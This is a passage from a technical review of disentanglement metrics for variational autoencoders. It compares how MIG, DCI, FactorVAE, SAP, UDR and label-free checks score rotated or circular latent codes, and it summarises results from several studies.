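Both methods that fix a factor give the 30-degree latents a perfect score. With $x$ fixed, $u$ changes by half of any change in $y$, and $v$ by 0.87 of it, so $u$ always varies less. With $y$ fixed, $v$ always varies less. This difference is enough for the classifier and the majority vote to identify the fixed factor every time. For this dot, any rotation of less than 45 degrees gets a perfect score for the same reason. The FactorVAE score therefore detects only which latent lines up better with each factor here, although Chen and colleagues credit it with detecting whether latents line up with factors.

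Modularity is almost as lenient, because it squares the mutual information. The latent $u$ carries 1 bit about $x$ and 0.21 bits about $y$, so the squared ratio is only 0.04 and the score is 0.96. DCI instead uses the weights, 0.87 and 0.5. Their shares of the total are 63 and 37 per cent, which the entropy formula treats as almost even, so the DCI score is low.

A traversal of $u$ shows a dot moving at a slant, mostly sideways and partly upwards. This can score as nearly disentangled or far from it, depending on the formula, though all of these formulas are reasonable ways to turn the same definition into a number.

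### An angle stored in two latents

Splitting a factor between latents also divides the metrics. Suppose that images vary in the rotation $\theta$ and the scale of a shape, that a full turn contains 40 distinguishable angles, and that a model has three latents:

$$z_1 = \sin\theta, \qquad z_2 = \cos\theta, \qquad z_3 = \text{scale}$$

Most sine values correspond to two possible angles, so $z_1$ carries all but about one bit of the information about rotation. The cosine carries the same amount, so the gap between them is zero and rotation contributes 0 to the MIG. Scale contributes 1, and averaging the two gives a MIG of 0.5 for the whole code.

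DCI disentanglement, by contrast, is perfect, because $z_1$ and $z_2$ each have an importance share of 1 for rotation and 0 for scale. Modularity is perfect for the same reason. The BetaVAE and FactorVAE scores are also perfect, because $z_1$ and $z_2$ both stop varying when rotation is fixed, and either one correctly identifies rotation.

Suppose two of a model's three latents encode the sine and cosine of an object's rotation angle. If a flexible predictor relies equally on both, DCI's completeness score for rotation is only $1 - \log_3 2$, or 0.37. Adding seven unused latents changes the base of the logarithm to ten and raises the score to 0.70. A linear predictor would not work here, because the angle is not a weighted sum of its sine and cosine. Eastwood and Williams give codes of this kind as a reason for using random forests.

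The SAP score depends on the direction from which the angles are measured, because SAP fits a straight line to a circular quantity. With angles numbered from 0 to 360 degrees, the sine has an $R^2$ of 0.61 with the angle and the cosine has an $R^2$ of zero, so the gap is 0.61. If the dataset's designer had measured the angles from a direction 45 degrees away, both latents would have an $R^2$ of 0.30 and the gap would be zero, even though the images and the code would be the same.

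Ridgeway and Mozer argue that disentanglement should not require one latent per factor, using the example of rotation encoded as a sine and cosine. A single latent running from 0 to 360 degrees puts the nearly identical images at 1 and 359 degrees at opposite ends of its range, whereas the sine and cosine keep them close together. The pair also scores higher on their explicitness measure for rotation, at 1 compared with about 0.76 for the single latent. The sine and cosine place the 40 angles on a circle, where a straight line can separate any one angle from the others, so a linear classifier can identify each angle perfectly. On a single axis, a linear classifier can do this only for the two angles at the ends. Ridgeway and Mozer add that requiring a minimal code may make training harder, because fewer solutions are acceptable.

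The argument for the MIG's stricter view is that people have to use the latents. Someone with one slider for the sine of a shape's angle and another for the cosine has to move both to turn the shape steadily. As a compromise for SAP, Kumar and colleagues suggest grouping latents that encode the same factor and computing the gap between groups. However, they propose forming the groups from correlations between latents, and the sine and cosine of an angle are uncorrelated over a full turn, so this method would not group them.

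## Where the metrics disagree and what a high score means

A representation that stores an angle in two latents can score anywhere from 0 to 1, depending on the metric. This matters in practice only if the choice of metric changes which trained models look best. Locatello and colleagues ran the largest test of whether it does, in the same paper as their impossibility theorem.

### Twelve thousand models

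Locatello and colleagues trained six methods on seven datasets. The methods were β-VAE, FactorVAE, β-TCVAE, AnnealedVAE and both versions of DIP-VAE. Four of the datasets already existed (dSprites, 3D Shapes, Cars3D and SmallNORB, which contains photographs of toys). The other three were versions of dSprites with random colours, a noisy background, or a patch of Munch's *The Scream* behind the shape. They trained each method on each dataset at six regularisation strengths, with 50 random seeds per strength, for a total of 12,600 models. All the models had the same convolutional architecture and ten latents. They fixed the settings in advance so that no method got extra tuning.

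They then ranked the models by each of the six metrics and compared the rankings. On dSprites and its coloured and *Scream* versions, every metric except Modularity correlated strongly with the others, but the correlations were mild on the remaining datasets. The BetaVAE and FactorVAE scores agreed especially well, as did the MIG and DCI disentanglement. The agreement between the MIG and DCI disentanglement is less obvious, because the MIG falls when two latents share a factor, while DCI disentanglement falls when one latent serves several factors. Rotating the axes causes both faults, which may be why the two scores move together in trained VAEs.

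Metrics that agree on trained models can still measure different things. The BetaVAE and FactorVAE metrics agreed well in the large experiment, but *Enriching Disentanglement* (2023) shows that they can disagree completely on codes built by hand. A rotated code scored 0.96 on the BetaVAE metric but 0.34 on the FactorVAE metric, about the same as a random code (0.33). Another entangled code, labelled "misalignment", had perfect scores on the BetaVAE metric, MIG and DCI disentanglement but scored zero on the FactorVAE metric.

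#### Methods, settings and seeds

Locatello and colleagues also found that the method alone explained 37 per cent of the variance in scores on average. The method and regularisation strength together explained 59 per cent. The random seed accounted for the remaining 41 per cent, slightly more than the method did. A good run at a poor setting often scored higher than a bad run at a good one, and no method was consistently best.

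Locatello and colleagues also tested how well a good setting transfers. They picked the setting with the highest score for one seed, metric and dataset, trained a model with it under a new seed, and compared that model with a randomly chosen one. The table gives the share of 10,000 trials in which the chosen setting did at least as well.

| | Same dataset | Different dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Same metric | 80.7% | 59.3% |
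| Different metric | 62.6% | 54.9% |

Random choice would win about half the time. Changing only the metric removes almost as much of the advantage over random choice as moving to a different dataset. A setting tuned for one metric is therefore only a little better than a random one under a different metric.

#### Correlated means

Most metrics use the mean of each posterior, while most training penalties act on sampled latents. Locatello and colleagues found that stronger regularisation generally lowered the total correlation of the samples but raised that of the means. DIP-VAE-I was the exception, because it penalises the covariance of the means directly.

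Sampling noise can hide correlation between latents. Suppose the means of two latents each have a variance of 0.2 across the dataset and a correlation of 0.5, so their covariance is 0.1. Posterior noise with a variance of 0.8 raises the variance of each sampled latent to 1. The noise is independent across latents, so the covariance stays at 0.1 and the correlation between samples is only 0.1. The penalty is then small, but a researcher who uses the means still gets correlated values.

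### A different winner for each metric

Galperin and Köthe (2026), in *From Core to Detail*, compared VAEs with their own model, the entropy-ordered flow. A flow is an invertible network with as many latents as the image has pixel values. Theirs has a penalty, weighted by λ, that pushes the columns of the decoder's Jacobian towards orthogonality, the property that Rolínek and colleagues had linked to disentanglement in VAEs. After training, they ranked the flow's latents by how much the data vary along each and scored the top ten. Each VAE had ten latents. These are the average scores on 3D Shapes, with the best in each column in bold.

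| Model | MIG | DCI disentanglement | FactorVAE score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flow, λ = 1 | 0.15 | **0.52** | 0.80 |
| Flow, λ = 0.1 | 0.17 | 0.41 | 0.70 |
| AnnealedVAE | **0.35** | 0.20 | 0.68 |
| β-TCVAE | 0.31 | 0.42 | 0.71 |
| β-VAE | 0.22 | 0.25 | **0.83** |
| FactorVAE | 0.13 | 0.14 | 0.73 |

A different model scores highest on each metric. The β-VAE's lead on the FactorVAE score is not reliable, since its runs had a standard deviation of 0.15. The flow and AnnealedVAE rank in opposite order on the other two metrics, and the differences are much larger than the variation between runs, although each average covers only three or four runs.

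The reversal comes largely from the colours. The floor, wall and object in 3D Shapes each take one of ten hues, spaced evenly around the colour circle. The flow represents each hue as a position on a closed loop, which takes two latents, like an angle stored as a sine and a cosine. A hue stored this way adds almost nothing to the MIG but does not lower DCI disentanglement. Three of the six factors are hues, so the flow's MIG cannot rise much above 0.5 even if the other three get perfect scores.

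Both scores are correct for this code. DCI is the better guide to whether moving a latent will change anything besides the wall's colour, and the MIG is the better guide to whether a single latent controls that colour.

The metrics disagree more when the models being compared have different numbers of latents. *An Empirical Study on Disentanglement of Negative-free Contrastive Learning* (2022) compared VAEs with BYOL, which learns without a decoder and produces far more latents. The ranking of the methods often changed from one metric to the next. The paper attributes this to biases that depend on the number of latents, and proposes a metric called MED to correct for them.

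### When the images contradict the score

Abdi, Abolmaesumi and Fels (2019), in *A Preliminary Study of Disentanglement With Insights on the Inadequacy of Metrics*, describe their entry to a NeurIPS disentanglement challenge. They trained six kinds of VAE on computer-generated images of objects held by a robot arm and scored them on five metrics: DCI, the FactorVAE score, SAP, the MIG and the Interventional Robustness Score (IRS), which measures how far a latent can move when factors other than its own change. They then divided each score by the best score on that metric and added up the results. The table gives two of the metrics, and the total both with and without the IRS.

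| Method | FactorVAE score | IRS | Total | Total without IRS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| β-TCVAE | 0.46 | 0.65 | 4.71 | 3.71 |
| FactorVAE | 0.45 | 0.58 | 4.61 | 3.72 |
| β-VAE | 0.50 | 0.52 | 4.60 | 3.80 |
| InfoVAE | 0.52 | 0.51 | 4.59 | 3.80 |
| DIP-VAE-I | 0.59 | 0.36 | 4.35 | 3.80 |
| DIP-VAE-II | 0.58 | 0.34 | 4.02 | 3.50 |

β-TCVAE came first, but only because of the IRS. Without the IRS it drops to fifth place. The FactorVAE score and the IRS put the six methods in nearly opposite orders.

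The traversals matched neither. Abdi and colleagues judged from them that no model was truly disentangled. They found the most promising traversals in DIP-VAE-II, which had the lowest total and used twice as many latents as the other models. They concluded that all five metrics were inadequate for evaluating disentanglement. *How to Not Measure Disentanglement* (2019) cites this result and gives a theoretical reason for it. A metric should give high scores to representations that are disentangled by definition and low scores to entangled ones, and most of the usual metrics fail at least one of these requirements.

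The challenge entry is weak evidence about which method is best, because it gives one score per method, the challenge limited training to eight hours, and Abdi and colleagues say they did not search the settings thoroughly. But a metric should be able to identify a badly trained model too, so these limits do not explain why the metrics disagree.

Fil and colleagues, whose dSprites traversals looked poor despite almost perfect BetaVAE scores, also found that high scores on this metric are easy to get. In their tests without the shape factor, a β-VAE with β at 4 averaged 89.1 per cent and PCA averaged 89.0, so a score at that level means little. They tuned independent component analysis to reach 83.9 per cent, compared with the 42.0 that Higgins and colleagues reported. Fil and colleagues suspect that dSprites is too easy.

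In both cases, decoded images showed that the score was misleading, although they are usually the weaker evidence. They could do this because one clear exception refutes a claim of disentanglement, however good the average score is. The favourable judgment of DIP-VAE-II deserves less trust, because Abdi and colleagues based it on traversals from a single random image per model. A low score and a traversal row in which only one factor changes can both be right, for example when that factor is split between two latents.

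The score and the images can also differ because the usual metrics test only the encoder, while the decoder produces the images. Galperin and Köthe compared FactorVAEs trained on CelebA with different random seeds. About six latents had nearly the same values in both runs of a pair, with squared correlations of at least 0.95. Galperin and Köthe then compared how changing each latent altered the decoded image, on a scale where 1 means the same direction of change. Agreement for the six best-matched latents ranged from 0.70 to 0.89. Two latents can therefore have nearly the same values across a dataset and still change an image differently, which the usual metrics cannot detect.

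### Scoring directions instead of axes

All the usual metrics except DCI informativeness depend on factors lining up with the latent axes. It is reasonable to expect this of VAEs because their posteriors are diagonal. Other autoencoders have deterministic encoders and are trained to match only the aggregate posterior to the prior. With a standard Gaussian prior, that objective doesn't favour any particular rotation of the axes, so these models can separate the factors well and still score badly on these metrics.

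In *Disentanglement Analysis in Deep Latent Variable Models Matching Aggregate Posterior Distributions*, Saha, Joshi and Whitaker (2025) look for the best direction for each factor before they compute a score.

1. Fix one factor at a random value, let the others vary, and encode a set of images.
2. Run PCA on the codes and keep the direction in which they vary least.
3. Repeat this for many values of the same factor.
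4. Find the single direction that best fits all the directions from step 2.

The dot with diagonal latents shows why this works. If $x$ is fixed and $y$ varies, the codes spread out along one line:

$$(u, v) = \frac{x}{\sqrt{2}}(1, 1) + \frac{y}{\sqrt{2}}(1, -1)$$

When $x$ is fixed, the codes do not vary in the direction $(1, 1)$, so PCA returns that direction for $x$. It returns $(1, -1)$ for $y$. Projecting the codes onto these two directions recovers $x$ and $y$.

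The PCA MIG is the ordinary MIG of the projected codes. For the PCA FactorVAE score, one repeats the first two steps and checks whether the least variable direction is closest to the direction found for the correct factor. The diagonal latents, which had a MIG of zero and a FactorVAE score at chance, get perfect scores on both. The table gives some results on 3D Shapes, averaged over ten seeds. WAE and AVAE are autoencoders that match only the aggregate posterior.

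| Model | MIG | PCA MIG | FactorVAE score (%) | PCA FactorVAE score (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VAE | 0.13 | 0.15 | 56.2 | 55.0 |
| β-TCVAE | 0.40 | 0.46 | 75.5 | 76.7 |
| WAE | 0.05 | 0.20 | 48.5 | 52.3 |
| AVAE | 0.08 | 0.67 | 72.9 | 91.9 |

The AVAE's MIG goes from the second lowest in the table to the highest, and its FactorVAE score from second place to first. The scores of the VAE and the β-TCVAE hardly change. The WAE gains less because its directions are not at right angles. Traversals along the new directions support the AVAE's score, since each changes a single factor, except that the object's colour changes slightly with its shape. In the β-TCVAE, object colour is mixed with scale, and wall colour with viewing angle.

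These scores describe the directions that the procedure finds, rather than the model's own latents. The AVAE's original axes are still as entangled as its MIG of 0.08 suggests, and moving one of its six sliders at random changes several things at once. A researcher can build new sliders along the directions found, but the procedure needs labelled factors. The PCA scores are a fair test of whether a model has separated the factors somewhere in its latent space, which is a weaker claim than disentanglement.

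The procedure may also fail when a latent is unused. Saha and colleagues trained every model with six latents, although dSprites has only five factors. If the spare latent collapses to the prior, its mean hardly varies, and PCA will identify it as the least variable direction whichever factor is fixed. This could explain why the β-TCVAE's FactorVAE score on dSprites fell from 75.6 to 69.1 per cent under the new method. Kim and Mnih avoided this problem in the original metric by removing collapsed latents first.

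### Other faults and corrections

Mahon, Shah and Lukasiewicz (2023) describe two further problems in *Correcting Flaws in Common Disentanglement Metrics*. The first is that most metrics match each factor to its most informative latent separately, so two factors can be matched to the same latent. For example, in a dataset of blue or yellow squares and circles, one latent might be 0 for every blue square, 1 for every yellow circle, and random for the rest. This latent predicts colour correctly 75 per cent of the time, and shape equally well. If a second latent is pure noise, the first latent is the best match for both factors. If the second latent then improves and predicts shape 70 per cent of the time, the code is closer to having one latent per factor, yet its MIG, SAP and DCI scores all fall.

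The second problem is that metrics that evaluate latents one at a time, such as the MIG and SAP, miss information carried only by a combination of latents. Suppose two latents each take the value 0 or 1 at random, but are equal whenever the object is blue and different whenever it is yellow. The pair then determines the colour, although neither latent alone gives any information about it.

Mahon and colleagues correct the first fault by assigning each factor its own latent, choosing the assignment that maximizes the total information. They then compute two scores, both of which should be high. Single-neuron classification (SNC) is the accuracy with which the assigned latent predicts its factor, adjusted for chance. Neuron knockout (NK) is the drop in a neural network's accuracy when it predicts the factor without that latent.

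SNC and the accuracy lost by removing a factor's assigned latent are usually both low. For β-TCVAE on 3D Shapes, a network with access to all the latents predicted the factors with 99.9 per cent accuracy, but SNC was only 20.1 per cent, and removing the assigned latent reduced accuracy by only 8.1 percentage points. Most of the information about each factor was therefore available elsewhere in the code. Entanglement may not account for all of the low SNC, since a hue stored as a loop across two latents would also lower it. Such a loop is a less likely explanation for the small loss after removing a latent, because the remaining latent would leave the hue ambiguous and accuracy should fall further.

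Joshi, Saulus and colleagues (2026), in *Who Guards the Guardians?*, tested metrics on codes that they built from formulas, so that any wrong score had to come from the metric. Besides DCI, they examined two metrics that are common in work on recovering true factors. The mean correlation coefficient (MCC) pairs each factor with one latent and averages the correlations. $R^2$ measures how well a predictor recovers the factors from all the latents together. Each metric failed in at least one common situation:

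- When the true factors were strongly correlated, the MCC of an entangled code rose as high as 0.97.
- When a code contained only some of the factors, the MCC was still 1, even with a single factor left.
- When an entangled code had ten times as many latents as factors, its DCI disentanglement was about 0.80, compared with 0.42 when it had one and a half times as many.
- When the code was pure noise and there were only two samples per latent, the MCC was 0.83.

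$R^2$ was the most robust of the three, but, like DCI informativeness, it gives the same score to a disentangled code and a rotated version of it.

Joshi and colleagues recommend comparing a code's score with that of a random code of the same size, and warn against trusting the MCC when there are fewer than about ten samples per latent. Small VAEs rarely run into this limit. Galperin and Köthe, for example, used 20,000 images to score ten latents. The limit matters more for large pretrained networks with thousands of latents and only a few hundred labelled examples.

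A list of factors can also include redundant ones. Joshi and colleagues give the example of a circuit with a resistor, described by temperature, resistance, current and voltage. Temperature determines the resistance, and resistance and current together determine the voltage, so a code with only temperature and current loses no information. $R^2$ and DCI can account for a redundant factor when it depends on one other factor. But in tests where a factor depended on two others, as voltage does, they scored the complete code as if it were missing information.

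In the experiments of the review *Measuring Disentanglement* (2020), metrics that train a predictor, such as DCI, did best, as long as the researcher chose the predictor's settings carefully. The review recommends a separate score for each property instead of one number for all of them. *Towards an Improved Metric for Evaluating Disentangled Representations* (2024) adds that metrics that test whether each latent represents only one factor generally don't test whether only one latent represents each factor, and that scores from the information-based metrics depend on how the researcher divides the values into bins. The survey *Disentangled Representation Learning* (2022) describes UNIBOUND, a newer metric based on the information that only one latent provides about a factor.

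### What a high score predicts

One argument for disentangled representations is that they should make later tasks easier to learn from few examples. Locatello and colleagues tested this with the simplest such task, predicting the factors from the latents. They divided a classifier's accuracy after training on 100 examples by its accuracy after 10,000. Models with higher disentanglement scores did not reliably have higher ratios, which they should have had if disentanglement helped with small samples.

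Accuracy rose with most of the scores on the versions of dSprites, and to some extent on 3D Shapes, possibly only because the metrics partly measure how much information the latents contain. Locatello and colleagues caution that few of their models were well disentangled, so better disentangled models might show a benefit. They did not test whether a high score makes a model more interpretable.

A harder test uses new combinations of familiar factors. If a model encodes shape and size separately, it should recognise a large square even if it has seen only small squares and other large shapes. Mahon and colleagues removed every image with a particular combination of shape and size from the training data, trained a model and a classifier on the rest, and tested both on the removed images. The table gives the β-VAE's accuracy, adjusted so that zero means random guessing.

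| Dataset and factor | Familiar combinations (%) | New combinations (%) |
|---|---|---|
| dSprites, shape | 82.4 | 0.0 |
| dSprites, size | 66.2 | 61.6 |
| 3D Shapes, shape | 96.3 | 33.0 |
| 3D Shapes, size | 96.9 | 67.7 |

A model trained with labels for every factor classified almost every familiar image correctly on dSprites and 3D Shapes, but did hardly any better than random guessing on new combinations of factors. The classifier might be part of the reason, since its training also excluded those combinations. Mahon and colleagues take the even worse results of a linear classifier as evidence against this explanation. But linear classifiers also did poorly on familiar dSprites images, so the comparison is inconclusive.

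Models with higher disentanglement scores tended to be more accurate on new combinations. Across all three datasets, the correlation with accuracy was 0.85 for SNC, 0.57 for the MIG, 0.46 for DCI disentanglement and 0.31 for SAP. The comparison covers only six models, and accuracy was near chance on two of the datasets, so these correlations partly reflect the difference between 3D Shapes and the other two. On 3D Shapes alone, the correlation was 0.85 for SNC and 0.80 for the MIG. In 2020, Montero, Ludwig and colleagues had found no such relationship when they judged models by the error in their reconstructed images.

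In *Lost in Latent Space*, Montero, Bowers and colleagues (2022) returned to the question with much better disentangled models. They gave each model two images and an instruction such as "shape", and trained it to draw the first image with the shape from the second. This task encourages the model to represent the factors separately, and the models they examined typically scored above 0.95 on a version of DCI. In the dSprites test, squares never appeared in the right half of a training image, but hearts and ovals did.

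The models still failed. Given a square on the right to reconstruct, they typically drew a shape in the correct place but of the wrong kind, such as an oval. The encoder was also at fault. When Montero and colleagues plotted the latents, they found that it had placed the unfamiliar squares among the codes of shapes that had appeared on that side in training. They then trained encoders to output the true factor values directly, which makes the latents disentangled by design, and these encoders made the same mistake.

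This is a serious failure for anyone who wants to interpret the latents. A person who had correctly learned which latent stands for shape would still misread its value for a square on the right as a different shape. This error does not show up in a score computed on familiar combinations.

Similar models succeeded when the missing combination involved factors that affect separate parts of the image. After training on 3D Shapes without certain pairs of floor and wall colours, they encoded and drew those pairs correctly. A model can learn the floor's pixels and the wall's pixels independently, but shape and position jointly determine the same pixels, so the model has to learn how the two combine.

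This also explains some earlier successes. Watters and colleagues had reported that their decoder helped a VAE handle unseen positions, and Montero and colleagues reproduced the result with images of a single circle. The same decoder failed when the images could contain either a triangle or a square and one of the two never appeared in the middle during training. A model with a separate discrete latent for shape also failed, which rules out the explanation that continuous latents are a poor fit for categories.

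## Checks for data without labelled factors

Scores such as the MIG and DCI compare latents with known factor values, which most photographs, medical scans and spreadsheets lack. Some training metrics, such as the reconstruction error and the total correlation, need no labels, but Locatello and colleagues found that these did not reliably identify the more disentangled of their 12,600 models. Researchers have tried other checks, such as comparing repeated runs, working out from pairs of images which latent changed, measuring traversals instead of judging them by eye, and passing decoded images back through the encoder. Each check assumes something about how a good latent behaves, and some still need labels.

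### Agreement between training runs

*Unsupervised Model Selection for Variational Disentangled Representation Learning* (Duan, Matthey and colleagues, 2019) introduced Unsupervised Disentanglement Ranking (UDR). It relies on Rolínek and colleagues' argument that a diagonal posterior steers a VAE towards particular axes. If that argument is right, disentangled runs on the same data should learn the same latents, apart from order and sign, while entangled runs can mix the factors in many different ways. UDR has four steps.

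1. Train several models with different random seeds for each setting.
2. Pair each model with others that have the same setting but a different seed.
3. For each pair, predict every latent of one model from all the latents of the other with a lasso, and put the sizes of the weights in a table.
4. Turn each table into a score, and give each model the median score of its pairs.

The score is high when each latent in one model matches a single latent in the other. Each informative latent gets a value equal to its largest weight squared, divided by the sum of its weights. The score is the average of these values across both models.

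If one run on the dot images learns $(x, y)$ and another learns $(y, -x)$, each latent has a single weight of 1, so the score is 1. If the second run learns the diagonal latents instead, each latent has two weights of 0.71 and the score is 0.5/1.41, or about 0.35. If every run ended up at a random angle, the median score would be about 0.65.

To validate UDR, Duan and colleagues used 3,600 of the models that Locatello and colleagues had trained on dSprites and 3D Shapes. UDR's average rank correlation with four metrics that require labels (the BetaVAE and FactorVAE scores, the MIG and DCI disentanglement) was 0.54. It rose to 0.60 when they compared models across all settings instead of within a single setting. The four metrics correlated with each other only slightly more strongly, at 0.67 on average.

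The agreement varied more for individual methods. For β-TCVAE, the correlation with the MIG was about 0.8 on 3D Shapes, but on dSprites it was only 0.40 within settings and 0.67 across settings. The number of pairs per model mattered less. For β-VAEs on dSprites, the correlation with the BetaVAE score was 0.51 with five pairs and 0.61 with 45.

UDR cannot find a single good model among bad ones, because no other model resembles it. It also doesn't penalise missing factors, so two runs that encode only horizontal position get a perfect score. Duan and colleagues acknowledge that incomplete models often outrank complete ones, and suggest comparing models with the same number of informative latents.

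Circular factors cause a different error in UDR. Suppose that two runs both store an object's angle as a sine and a cosine, but measure it from directions 45 degrees apart. Both keep rotation separate from every other factor, yet their UDR score is 0.35, the same as for the mismatched dot models. The score is low because an angle varies around a circle, and UDR assumes that each factor varies along a single line.

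### Guessing which latent changed

If changing a latent always has the same simple effect, a few examples should be enough to recognise that effect. Zhu, Xu and Tao (2020) based a score on this idea in *Learning Disentangled Representations with Latent Variation Predictability*.

1. Pick a latent at random and draw two codes that differ only in that latent.
2. Decode both codes and subtract one image from the other.
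3. Repeat until there are 10,000 difference images, and record which latent changed in each.
4. Train a network on a small share of these images to identify the latent that changed, and measure its accuracy on the rest.
5. Do all this three times and average the accuracies.

Each latent's index number serves as the label, so nobody needs to know the factors. The method also works for image generators without an encoder, because it doesn't use one. On dSprites and 3D Shapes, the network trained on only 100 difference images. With thousands, it could learn to recognise even a complicated effect, and the score would no longer separate good models from bad ones.

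The score had a correlation of 0.82 with the FactorVAE score on 3D Shapes, but only 0.56 on dSprites. The lower figure came mostly from β-VAEs with a high β, which did not encode shape or rotation. Their remaining latents, for position and scale, were easy to tell apart, so these models scored well. Excluding these models raised the correlation to 0.79.

Zhu and colleagues also used the idea as a training objective, adding it to CascadeVAE, a VAE with both continuous and discrete latents. On dSprites, the predictability score rose from 59.2 to 65.5 per cent, while the FactorVAE score rose only from 91.3 to 91.7. The check is therefore weaker evidence for a model trained on it.

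Among several models compared on CelebA, FactorVAE had the highest predictability (75.0 per cent) but the worst FID (73.9). FID is a distance between generated and real images, and is lower when the generated images are more realistic. The most realistic images again came from the model whose latents were hardest to tell apart, an ordinary adversarial image generator with an FID of 20.4 and a predictability of 12.9 per cent.

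### Measuring a traversal

Nobody can judge a traversal by eye if the data are columns of numbers. Lang and colleagues, who proposed bfVAE, also devised FVH-LT (Feature Variance Heterogeneity via Latent Traversal), which measures how much each output feature varies during a traversal. A feature is one pixel of an image or one column of a table.

1. Train the VAE several times. Lang and colleagues used ten runs for most datasets.
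2. Take a data item and sweep one latent over evenly spaced values around its posterior mean. Hold the other latents at values drawn from their posteriors.
3. Decode every code in the sweep and calculate the variance of each feature.
4. Average the variances over the data items. Repeating this for every latent gives a table with one row per latent and one column per feature.
5. Match the rows from different runs, since latent 3 in one run may correspond to latent 7 in another. The run with the most informative latents is the reference, and the rows whose variances correlate most strongly are matched first.
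6. Average the matched tables.

The decoder's Jacobian explains what the entries mean. If $J_{jk}$ is the rate at which feature $j$ changes with latent $k$, moving the latent by a small amount $\delta$ changes the feature by about $J_{jk}\delta$. The variance over the sweep is therefore

$$s_{jk}^2 \approx J_{jk}^2\,\text{Var}(\delta).$$

For a sweep from $-a$ to $a$ with many steps, $\text{Var}(\delta)$ is about $a^2/3$. A feature that rises by 2 for each unit of the latent has a variance of about 12 in a sweep from −3 to 3. The formula is accurate for a linear decoder but can fail over a long sweep of a nonlinear one. Squaring the slope removes its sign, so the table cannot show whether two features rise together or move in opposite directions.

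#### The separation index

Lang and colleagues summarise the table in a single number, the Latent Space Separation Index (LSSI). Let $A_k$ be the row for latent $k$, and let $\|\cdot\|_1$ be the sum of the absolute values of a row's entries. Then

$$\text{LSSI} = c_1 c_2\,\frac{\sum_{k<j}\big\|\,|A_k| - |A_j|\,\big\|_1}{\sum_{k<j}\left(\|A_k\|_1 + \|A_j\|_1\right)}.$$

The fraction is 1 when no feature responds to more than one latent and 0 when all rows are identical. The factor $c_1$ lowers the index if many features respond only weakly to every latent, and $c_2$ lowers it if one or two latents account for most of the variation.

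The index can also summarise the results of a second method, DBSR-LS (Dirty Block Sparse Regression in Latent Space), which tests the encoder instead of the decoder. It predicts the posterior mean of each latent from the input features, using a linear model that sets most weights to zero. The method separates weights that several latents share from weights specific to one latent, and keeps the specific ones. It can miss nonlinear relationships, and it required too much computation to run on CelebA.

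The table compares the index from FVH-LT with two labelled metrics on the simulated data with 15 columns and four factors.

| Model | LSSI | BetaVAE score | FactorVAE score |
|---|---|---|---|
| bfVAE | 0.89 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| FactorVAE | 0.81 | 0.99 | 0.90 |
| DIP-VAE-I | 0.63 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| VAE | 0.54 | 0.96 | 0.84 |
| DIP-VAE-II | 0.50 | 0.94 | 0.81 |
| β-VAE | 0.37 | 0.90 | 0.89 |

The index is consistent with the labelled metrics for the top two models but not for the rest, although Lang and colleagues say that it rises and falls consistently with them. β-VAE has the lowest index but the third-highest FactorVAE score, and DIP-VAE-I has the third-highest index but the lowest BetaVAE score. On the simulated data with 100 columns, β-VAE is the worst by a wide margin on the index and both metrics.

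FVH-LT is most useful on real tables, where the columns already have names. On white wine data, one latent mainly changed fixed acidity, citric acid and pH, another changed chlorides, and a third changed volatile acidity. A fourth changed density, alcohol, residual sugar and total sulphur dioxide. A winemaker could check whether these groups make sense without looking at decoded images.

FVH-LT and DBSR-LS can rank models differently. On match statistics from the 2018 football World Cup, β-VAE had a higher index than bfVAE under FVH-LT (0.20 against 0.13) but a lower one under DBSR-LS (0.40 against 0.46).

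On images, the index was low for every model. The best results were 0.12 on CelebA and 0.18 on MNIST, both from bfVAE. One reason is that the index measures whether latents affect different pixels, not different factors. Turning a head changes many of the same pixels as changing hair or skin colour, so a model that separated these three factors perfectly could still have a low index. Lang and colleagues give a similar explanation for low values on gene activity data, where one gene may take part in several biological processes.

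### Encoding the decoded image

Leeb and colleagues test the decoder and the encoder together. They draw a code from the prior, replace one latent with a new random value, decode the old and new codes, and encode both images. If the two encodings differ in a latent that was not replaced, that latent is connected to the replaced one.

They collect the results in a response matrix. Let $h(z)$ be the code that results from decoding $z$ and encoding the image, and let $z'$ be the same code as $z$ with a new value for latent $j$. The response of latent $k$ is

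$$M_{jk} = \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}\left[\left(h_k(z') - h_k(z)\right)^2\right]}.$$

If the encoder recovers latent $j$ exactly, $M_{jj}$ is 1, because two independent draws from a standard Gaussian have an average squared difference of 2. If the latent has collapsed, $M_{jj}$ is 0. The off-diagonal entries measure how much changing one latent affects another. When an angle is stored as a sine and a cosine, both off-diagonal entries for the pair are well above zero. Leeb and colleagues recommend treating such a pair as one unit.

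These checks work without labels, but finding out what the latents mean requires them. If the factors are known, one can restrict a latent's new values to those that occur when only one factor varies. The resulting matrix shows how strongly each latent responds to each factor, and the Causal Disentanglement Score summarises it in a similar way to DCI disentanglement.

On 3D Shapes, increasing β from 1 to 8 in models with 12 latents raised this score from 0.44 to 0.71 and DCI disentanglement from 0.30 to 0.66. This agreement validates the labelled score, but not the label-free matrix.

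In one model, DCI linked two latents, 4 and 20, to the object's scale. The response matrix showed that changing latent 20 also changed latent 4, but not the other way round. From this and the labelled matrix, Leeb and colleagues concluded that latent 20 controls the scale and also affects the shape through latent 4, which is merely correlated with scale.

The method assumes that the encoder accurately encodes the decoder's images. If the encoder is insensitive to a side effect, such as a slight change in brightness, that side effect does not appear in the matrix. If the encoder encodes an unfamiliar image incorrectly, the matrix can also show a connection that the decoder doesn't have.

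### Interventions throughout the network

Roy, Misra and colleagues (2025), in *A Multi-Level Causal Intervention Framework for Mechanistic Interpretability in Variational Autoencoders*, intervene at four points.

- They change one factor in the input and record which latents and neurons respond.
- They change one latent and measure the effect on the decoded image.
- They copy a neuron's activation from one image's pass through the network into another's.
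- They change a factor in the input again, but let the change act through only one part of the network, to see how much of the total effect that part carries.

Changing a single factor in the input requires images with known factors, so only the interventions on latents and on single neurons are label-free. The main label-free measure is causal effect strength (CES):

$$\text{CES}(i) = \mathbb{E}_x\left[\|D(z) - D(\tilde{z}_i)\|^2\right]$$

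Here $D$ is the decoder and $\tilde{z}_i$ is the code $z$ with latent $i$ set to a chosen value. A related measure, specificity, is high when the change affects a small part of the image. Circuit modularity is high when changes to different factors activate different neurons, so it needs labels. (It is unrelated to Ridgeway and Mozer's Modularity.)

The study covered six kinds of model and five datasets, with three seeds each. These are the average results on two of the datasets, with circuit modularity measured at the latents.

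| Model | dSprites: DCI | CES | Circuit modularity | 3D Shapes: DCI | CES | Circuit modularity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
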